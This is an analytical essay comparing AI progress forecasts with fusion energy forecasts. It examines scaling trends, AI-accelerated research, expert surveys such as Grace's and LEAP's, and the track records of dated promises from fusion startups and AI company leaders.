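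This makes AI much more like Livermore's laser than like a tokamak. A forecaster who misjudges the next model finds out soon enough to correct the forecast, so on this test the comparison with fusion fails, at least for now. The interval may lengthen once training runs reach their limit, because further growth will then depend more on new buildings. Even so, two years is about a sixteenth of ITER's 33 years.

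### Can the next scale bring a surprise?

Around 1980, physicists found that adding heating power to tokamaks made the plasma leak heat faster, which no calculation had predicted. AI scaling laws are also fitted to past experiments, and no theory guarantees that they will hold at the next size.

AI developers do rely on a weaker form of regularity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's assumption that abilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. The assumption does not cover the pace of progress in calendar time. Experience up to 2025 fitted it well. Greenblatt noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps.

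The surprises so far have mostly been welcome and have mostly come from new methods. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch's index has since risen more than twice as fast as it did for models without that ability. Like the high-confinement mode that German physicists discovered by accident in 1982, these changes helped, but nobody could have predicted when they would come.

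The pace of AI progress has also surprised specialists recently. A METR study in November 2026 estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. AI forecasters have lately underestimated the speed of progress, whereas fusion forecasters usually overestimated it.

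AI progress could still slow unexpectedly. If reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, the slowdown could come when the remaining tasks are ones it can't check. That would resemble the tokamak curve in 1980, when records were still rising but the easy improvements were running out. We can't tell from the trend lines whether this will happen, because they are based mostly on tasks a computer can check.

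### Chips and electricity

The compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold each year, while the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold. The share of a year's new chip capacity that a single run takes therefore doubles annually. At that rate, a share of 1 percent would reach 100 percent in under seven years. The leading companies can expand their compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while because, as Epoch AI points out, others still hold most AI compute. Within a few years, the leading companies may hold so much of it that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production.

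The biggest AI data centres are already growing more slowly than the biggest training runs. The largest known data centre, in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site's computing power would slightly more than double each year.

Electricity supply is harder to increase than chip supply. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025. It says that shortages of grid connections, memory, chip packaging and power equipment limit growth, and that the grids in Texas, Northern Virginia and elsewhere cannot support all the planned projects (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026). Epoch AI, however, thinks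 the growth in compute, power and cost looks set to continue through 2030. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing power sold would rise nearly a hundredfold over five years, so both forecasts can hold only if chips become far more efficient very quickly.

AI compute trends share this fault in a milder form. A fusion plant needs tritium that nobody can supply, and no one has shown that a plant can breed its own. AI needs chips and power stations, which are ordinary products in short supply. Shortages would probably slow the growth of AI compute around 2030 without stopping it, and anyone who extends fivefold growth well beyond that date needs to explain where the electricity would come from.

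### A product that helps build its successor

AI models now write much of the code for the next models, so progress could speed itself up and make every extrapolation too slow.

OpenAI has published the most about how its researchers use agents. In October the median researcher's agent use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. According to The Rundown AI, the agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported a figure of about three in September. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months' use of the best agents.

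These figures measure activity, and a busy agent may produce nothing useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, acknowledged that overall progress would probably not keep up with them. The November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, described very uneven results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reported that agents did well on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Researchers complained about the agents' judgement. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

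METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. For eleven weeks its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

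- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI's help caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose that evidence was redacted, but outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. There was also no control group, since nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done without AI.

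In November Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what the doubling would imply for the researchers. She now works at METR but had no part in the study. Models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods. Let a be the share of the earlier growth that came from better methods, and m how many times faster those methods must now arrive. If compute grows as before and overall progress doubles,

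2 = (1 − a) + a × m

m is 3 if a is one half and 2.5 if a is two thirds, which is Cotra's range. Finding methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by about m², or six to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report twelve.

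The result depends heavily on METR's headline figure. With the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and a = 0.5, m is 1.8 and the speed-up in labour is only about three. Cotra's next step is the most uncertain. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research further, an extrapolation that she calls naive reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) within a year.

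Data from inside OpenAI and Google give less support to that extrapolation. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents finish with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI wrote in September that its people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

These findings conflict with METR's less than they seem. METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improve, while Naam's figures concern how reliably agents at other companies finish real tasks. An agent that often fails can still save time if its failures are easy to spot. AI could also be contributing heavily to progress even if that progress is no faster than before. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory needs more and more labour to keep the same pace, and AI may be supplying it. Figures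 as detailed as OpenAI's would help settle the matter, but Anthropic has not published them.

It is unclear whether AI's help with AI research will compound. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and its November tests found that models were weakest at judgement, including designing tests for AI. That design work is part of the research that would have to speed up. But even if the pace doubled only once and then held steady, the wait implied by any forecast that assumed the old rate would halve. Fusion forecasters never had to allow for anything similar. Cotra's naive extrapolation gives a date of November 2027, so it will be tested far sooner than Bhabha's forecast was.

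## Are surveys of AI experts better than fusion scientists' estimates?

A trend in compute or time horizons gives no date for transformative AI until someone judges what level is enough. Many people ask AI researchers for that judgement, much as reporters at Geneva in 1958 asked fusion scientists. The best AI surveys record opinion far more carefully than anything in fusion. Their organisers write to thousands of people, ask for probabilities instead of a single year, and repeat the same wording years later. It is harder to show that these opinions make better forecasts, and the older record of AI predictions is not encouraging.

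### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined AI forecasts much as Takeda's team later examined fusion forecasts. It used 257 predictions that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an advanced AI nonprofit, had collected from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's, which is close to AGI.

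Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint if the prediction was a range, the year given a 50 percent chance if it included probabilities, and the median answer if it was a poll. If a prediction was for AI slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged. He also separated people with expertise in AI or software from journalists, writers and amateurs.

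Predictions were commonly fifty years apart. The most common answer, that AI was 16 to 25 years away, appeared in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of the 33 others (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern in how far ahead they placed AI.

Experts therefore looked no better than journalists, though with groups this small the comparison could easily miss a real difference of ten or twenty percentage points. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster only weak evidence that experts favour that range. The cluster is worrying mainly because the predictions span six decades. If people in 1960, 1980 and 2000 all expect AI in about twenty years, the predicted date slips a year every year, as in the joke about fusion. But a forecaster who always says twenty years will be right once, and someone who said it in 2012 was predicting 2032,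 close to what the Metaculus crowd now expects.

A more cynical theory is that researchers predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed this in 2007 and called it the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 of the dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the expected death, so the theory failed.

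Armstrong and Sotala expected experts to do badly before looking at the data. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and feedback comes quickly, and badly when the task is unique and they get no feedback. Predicting when AI will arrive is a unique task with almost no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people estimate fairly well how long hard work will take, but not how long a new idea will take to arrive. For example, they doubted that anyone could say when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and guessed from its age that a proof was probably not close.

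A collection of published predictions also includes only people who wanted to make one. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach presented AI as imminent. Two years later the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London, and most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Those 50 years ended in 2022, so the majority was right. Like Teller's forecast for fusion, theirs became safer each year the technology didn't arrive. Still, the poll shows how different a field's views can look when someone asks the whole audience.

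### The same question three times

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 surveys about human-level AI since 1972. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts' median date was 2040 for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

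Katja Grace's series of surveys is the most useful because she has kept the wording almost fixed. In 2016 her team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much harder standard to meet than Müller and Bostrom's. The research project AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. The October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six conferences and journals and offered respondents $50.

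| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 4,270 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, showing how the chance of the event rises over time, and then averages the curves. The date in the table is the year the average curve reaches 50 percent. It need not be a date anyone believes in. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50 percent from 2030 to 2100.

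Actual disagreement is close to that scale. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it to take 74. Both groups published at the same conferences, and neither seniority nor number of citations noticeably affected the dates. By 2023 the gap had narrowed, and the Asian group's forecast was about 11 years earlier than everyone else's. Respondents seem to underestimate how much they differ, since only 10 percent thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing.

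With a response rate of 15 percent, enthusiasts may have answered while sceptics didn't. Grace replied in *FAQ* in October 2025 that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of the people who answered any question reached the end. Her team also compared people who replied with people who did not, and found that researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. The survey therefore underrepresents the people most likely to have seen unreleased models.

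Most survey respondents had not thought much about when such machines would arrive. In 2023, only 7.6 percent had given the question "a great deal" of thought. Fusion scientists who gave dates had often spent their careers on the problem, but many also needed governments to pay for the next machine. The AI researchers answered anonymously and stood to gain $50, so they had little reason to exaggerate but also little reason to think hard about their answers.

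### Why every job takes 69 years longer than every task

In all three surveys, the forecast date for automating every job was more than sixty years later than the date for outperforming people at every task, although jobs consist of tasks. Grace's team randomly assigned people to one question or the other, so the gap does not come from asking optimists one question and pessimists the other. The team says it does not know what causes the gap, but suggests several possibilities.

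Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about jobs, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may also have thought only of physical work when they read the word "occupation".

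Other respondents may have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, although Grace's team had told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The mistake is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it when they summarise the question about jobs as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

An even odder result from 2016 is that North Americans expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but did not expect it to be possible to automate the job of AI researcher for 124. They were in effect predicting that their own job would last 50 years after machines had surpassed people at everything. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last that would be automated, but AI has since advanced fastest in those fields.

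Experts' forecasts depend on how the question is phrased, even when the event is the same. In 2023, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The other half estimated how likely it was to happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but the forecasts reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years when people named the years and after 34 when they named the probabilities. The published forecast of 2047 combines both sets of answers, and nobody knows which form of the question gives better forecasts.

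Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), giving equal weight to the questions about tasks and jobs. In his analysis, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The same survey can fairly be described as showing that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 or that they think it unlikely before 2048.

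### How fast the dates moved

Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the expected wait was "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, having fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed since 2016, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. The slippage rate separates changes in the forecast date from the passage of time, and it is negative when the date moves earlier.

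| Period | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2022 to 2023 (14 months) | −11 | −41 |
| 2016 to 2023 | −1.9 | −3.0 |

Takeda's fusion data gave slippage rates of about 0.75 for a demonstration plant and 0.57 for a commercial one, so AI dates moved in the opposite direction over the whole period. But before 2022 some AI dates slipped much faster than fusion's. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier replies. This group's even-chance date for machines doing every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, a slippage rate of about 4. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but it gave no evidence that AI was getting closer.

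Zhang's team also surveyed new people, using an easier definition that required machines to do 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The forecast was 2060, slightly later than the 2058 the team got by reanalysing the 2016 answers to the harder question in the same way, even though an easier milestone should arrive sooner. AI Impacts warns that the new wording makes much of Zhang's data hard to compare with the other surveys. Still, researchers seem to have been forecasting very capable AI in general and paying little attention to the definition.

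The 13-year jump came between August 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Changes in the survey don't explain it. Respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as the wider group in 2023. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 37 years first reported in 2022.

A good forecaster's date may move a long way after surprising news, but it shouldn't move in a direction that anyone could have predicted. Someone who knows that next year's date will be earlier should give the earlier date now. Fusion forecasters' dates kept moving later for decades, so a reader could have improved on them by adding the usual delay. AI researchers' dates have moved both ways, so there is no obvious correction. On a line drawn from the 2016 survey to the 2023 one, the predicted time remaining reaches zero in about 2032, but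 that line rests on only three points, two of them almost level.

The jump is also hard to explain from the researchers' other answers. In both surveys they estimated dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven of them moved later. Respondents may have concluded that progress beyond the milestones would be faster, or the mood may have changed, as it did in the British press over ZETA.

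### Forecasts made in 2026

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The often-quoted 2047 forecast therefore reflects what researchers thought in October 2023, before the first reasoning models.

The best newer evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). LEAP uses "expert" broadly. Of the 277 experts in *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, think-tank researchers and people in industry.

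The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in April and May, of when AGI will arrive under one definition. The AI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

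Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply the two:

0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent by 2039

0.8 × 0.50 = 40 percent by 2050

0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent by 2065

The experts' overall chance therefore passes one half in the late 2050s, later than the headline suggests. (The products are approximate because each input is the median of a separate set of answers.) The date is also later than Grace's, which is surprising because the event excludes physical work, making it easier than Grace's, and the panel had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress.

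The same panel gave an average 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would rank with agriculture's or higher, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Its median estimate for AGI by 2039 was only about 20 percent. The experts may think AI can transform society without beating top professionals at everything. The difference may also come from comparing an average with a median, or again from the wording of the questions.

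Another complication is that the AGI question asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists. In an earlier wave, the institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would later answer, but at first reported their predictions as the probabilities of the events themselves. It reworded its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after a pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The panel's expected answers can differ greatly from the probabilities of the events. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance can reasonably expect hardly any panelists to report it later, because it probably won't have happened.

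Individuals who follow AI closely give earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of his main reasons was the speed of progress in mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so his argument depends on that progress spreading to fields where computers can't.

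Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil was arguing for a longer wait than others expect, yet his median is 76 years earlier than the one in Grace's 2023 survey.

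| Forecaster | Event | Middle or stated date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every job | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if this century |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the website's criteria | about 2033 |
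| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because surveys, forecasting websites and compute models all show it. This would be a strong argument if the methods were independent, but they overlap. The AI Futures Project based its original model on METR's time horizons, as *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains, and LEAP asks its panel to forecast the same measure. Metaculus's volunteers read the same news as everyone else. Similarly, Thonemann and Cockcroft agreed about fusion in 1958 because they worked in the same programme and had seen the same data.

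### Forecasts that have come due

The long-range dates can't be checked yet, but some short-range ones can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was about AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). Both groups had thought it very unlikely, although the experts' probability was nearly four times as high.

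AI nearly caught up with one of the LEAP panel's forecasts within weeks. The panel forecast the longest task that an AI would complete with 80 percent success on METR's test by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The METR-based estimates that Naam cites work out to more than six hours for OpenAI's and Google's models later in the year.

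The panel's longer forecast for the same test looks worse. Experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes

log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

which is five months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, or ten months at the older pace of one every seven. Either pace puts the date between October 2026 and early 2027.

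AI has beaten forecasts by even more in mathematics. In 2023 AI researchers expected that AI would not be able to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, until 2050. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late summer 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem whose solution date Armstrong and Sotala had thought nobody could predict.

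If the panel's experts had spread their 60 percent evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given about a 5 percent chance to a solution by then. The 2023 question was stricter because it required AI to work without further human input, so the 2050 forecast may not have been fully met, but it still looks far too late.

Some errors were about what AI could already do. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple, readable Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, in about 2027. In 2023 they said 2025, although the best models could arguably already do it. In 2016 researchers expected a machine-written bestseller in 2049, and in 2019 they moved the date to 2034.

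But these examples exaggerate the pattern, because a forecast for 2050 can be proved too late in 2026 but can't be proved too early until 2050. The only distant forecasts that can be scored so far are those whose milestones arrived ahead of time. A fair test would score every forecast for a fixed year together, including the ones about robots. The Olympiad and time-horizon forecasts have fixed dates, so they are better evidence than the bestseller or the Millennium problems, but they are only a handful of cases, and the institute singled out the Olympiad because it was surprising. Forecasters have also been too early, as when some expected an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025.

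Fusion officials were too optimistic about the next few years as well as the distant future, as their breakeven dates in the 1970s showed. AI researchers and superforecasters don't seem to share this habit. They have mostly been too pessimistic about the next few years, at least on tests that a computer can mark.

Moving the surveys' long-range dates earlier would probably make them more accurate for mathematics or programming, but it is riskier for full automation. Fusion's triple product rose more than ten-thousandfold between 1970 and 1997, so a forecaster in 1970 who expected only a tenfold gain would have been far too cautious about that measurement. If the same forecaster had also expected a fusion power station by 2000, that date would still have been too early.

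## How much are dates announced by companies worth?

Survey respondents answer anonymously and gain little from naming an early date. Company leaders forecast in public, often while raising money or courting customers, but they also see results that outsiders haven't seen. Private fusion is a good test of whether their incentives or their inside knowledge matters more, because many of the dates its companies announced have already passed.

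### Private fusion's record

More than 50 private companies now work on fusion, twice as many as five years ago. They raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The table covers four of the best known. "Late" means the announced date has passed but the event looks close, and "missed" means the date has passed with no sign of the event.

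| Company | Said in | Promise | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri Alpha | unclear | Commercial reactor | 2015–2020 | Missed, if the company gave this date |
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Prototype reactor | 2019 | Missed |
| Helion | 2014 | Energy breakeven | 2017 | Missed |
| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity | 2024 | Missed |
| Helion | 2023 | Plant online for Microsoft | 2028 | Not yet due, wording softened |
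| Commonwealth | 2018 | Full-scale prototype magnet | 2021 | Met |
| Commonwealth | 2021 | SPARC machine running | 2025 | Late |
| Commonwealth | 2024 | First power plant | early 2030s | Not yet due |

People often credit Tri Alpha, a California company now called TAE Technologies, with promising a commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. That promise is hard to trace to the company, which was so secretive that it had no website and would not name its investors. In Physics Today's *Could an outlier beat the establishment to fusion power*, Tri Alpha's Michl Binderbauer was "very confident" of getting enough net power but would not say whether the company needed more experimental machines before a commercial plant. Investors did not insist on a public timetable, and MIT Technology Review (2016) reported that they had put in nearly half a billion dollars by May 2016.

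The American defence company Lockheed Martin (2014) announced that its team could design, build and test a compact fusion reactor in under a year, and that it anticipated a prototype in five years, after several such rounds. No prototype had appeared by 2019, and none has since. A week after the announcement, the project's leader, Tom McGuire, said the company had gone public to find research partners, according to Physics Today's *Lockheed Martin looking for compact fusion reactor partners* (2014). He mentioned more than 200 successful test runs but gave no details of the measurements.

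### Helion, three years away since 2014

Helion, based in Washington state, has the longest record of dated promises. In 2014 the start-up incubator Y Combinator and another investor put $1.5 million into the company, and Y Combinator reported that Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, expected to break even on energy in three years. In November 2021 the company announced that its next machine, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, again three years away (Helion, 2021). A third-hand source, a Reddit user's list of the company's claims reprinted in SNS's *Profile on* (2025), includes one from October 2018 that similarly put breakeven less than three years away.

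Between 2014 and 2021, Helion's target date for net power moved from 2017 to 2024. It slipped one year per year, the same rate as ITER's after construction began. By mid-2026 no published result had confirmed net power from Polaris, Helion's prototype, according to Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up timeline*.

Helion's dates are earlier than its rivals' because it hopes to avoid the usual power station altogether. It fires two rings of plasma at each other, squeezes them with magnets, and lets the expanding plasma push back on the magnetic field, which drives a current directly in the surrounding coils. Kirtley argues that if the coils recover 95 percent of the energy, fusion has to supply only the rest. The formula for net power given earlier shows how much this would help. The surplus begins at a gain of

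Q = 1 / (c × h) − 1

which is about 2.6 for an ordinary magnetic plant. If Helion's coils turned 95 percent of the energy coming out into electricity (c) and nothing were lost on the way in (so that h is 1), it would be about 0.05. With c at 0.85, the lower figure that Helion's models suggest, it would be about 0.18, which JET exceeded in 1997 with a very different machine.

Several physicists doubt that Helion's plasma will last long enough for this to work. The harshest critic is John Slough, a co-founder who has since split with the company that grew out of his research. He told Scientific American that firing plasmas together at such speed makes them lose their magnetic field catastrophically. Kirtley replies that Slough relies on outdated models and that the pulses are too quick for many instabilities to grow. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded this year that a machine like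 Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Helion publishes very little data on how its plasma performs.

Helion (2023) announced that it would sell Microsoft electricity from its first fusion plant, though it did not yet know how to generate that electricity. The wording of the announcement has changed since then.

| When | What the company said |
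|---|---|
| May 2023 | Plant online by 2028, reaching 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up |
| 2025 | Plant expected to start producing electricity by 2028 |
| February 2026 | "First electrons to the grid" still on schedule |
| September 2026 | Plant to "begin initial operations" in 2028 |

The 2025 wording comes from Helion's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Kirtley gave the February assurance to Fortune (2026). The latest version is on the company's page *The world's first fusion power plant*. In *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, Neuhauser (2026) pointed out the change and noted that Helion does not define "initial operations".

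Neuhauser also quotes Helion's public affairs director, Jackie Siebens, who said there was "no universe" in which the plant would reach 50 megawatts in 2028. The 2023 announcement already allowed a year to reach full power, and an executive now says 2029 or 2030, so full power has slipped by a year at most. More seriously, the 2028 promise may no longer include any electricity. Helion has also lowered its goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine could meet the new goal while consuming far more electricity than it produced.

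### Commonwealth's smaller slips

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spin-off from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is building a tokamak called SPARC with unusually strong magnets. In 2018 the company and MIT gave themselves three years to build a full-scale magnet, and they tested it successfully in September 2021. This is the only promise in the first table that anyone has met, and it was for a component whose strength engineers could measure in an afternoon.

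SPARC is late. In 2021 the company planned to have it running in 2025. By May 2025 its leaders expected to complete it in 2026 (Becker, 2025, *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*). In August 2026 the company wrote on its blog that operation would start "in coming months" (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*). The start date has moved one or two years in five, a slippage rate of 0.2 to 0.4. That is much lower than Helion's, though building a machine is easier to schedule than getting a result from it.

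The date for a gain above 1 is harder to judge. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion machines take 10 to 15 years to get close to their best performance. Becker notes that the companies' timelines omit this period. Loarte's estimate fits the record of older machines. TFTR took about 12 years to reach its best gain, and the National Ignition Facility took 13 to pass breakeven.

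Commonwealth answers that it has a margin, because it designed SPARC for a gain above 10 and needs only 1 to break even. TFTR achieved 28 percent of its target, and if SPARC fell short by the same proportion, it would still reach a gain of 2.8. The Lausanne model of the high-confinement mode predicts that SPARC will have slightly too little heating power to enter that mode, but Shankland describes another route to breakeven that uses the magnets at full strength and does not need the mode. On this evidence, SPARC looks likely to exceed a gain of 1 within a few years of starting, but the evidence does not support predicting a particular date.

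A first commercial plant in the early 2030s is a much bolder promise. SPARC can run for only about 30 seconds at a time before heat threatens its magnets, and it has no lithium blanket for breeding tritium. TechSpot reports that Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, expects a pilot plant to produce net electricity by the late 2030s and a commercial reactor to follow around mid-century.

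### What AI leaders forecast

The heads of AI companies have given fewer checkable dates, partly because their most famous forecasts concern AGI, which each of them defines differently.

| Who | Said in | Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
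| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | Missed on most readings |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | AI that seems like an educated person in an hour's talk | 2025–2026 | Arguably met |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed, except at some companies |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed |
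| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Very powerful AI | 2027–2028 | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman | 2024 | Superintelligence possible in a few thousand days | 2030 or later | Not yet due |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Depends on "intern" |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | AGI in three to five years | 2028–2030 | Not yet due |

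The forecasts about self-driving cars by Musk, who runs Tesla, have the worst record here. In October 2016 he said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would cross the United States without the driver touching the controls. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla did not start carrying paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it put a few cars into service in Austin, Texas, each with an employee in the passenger seat.

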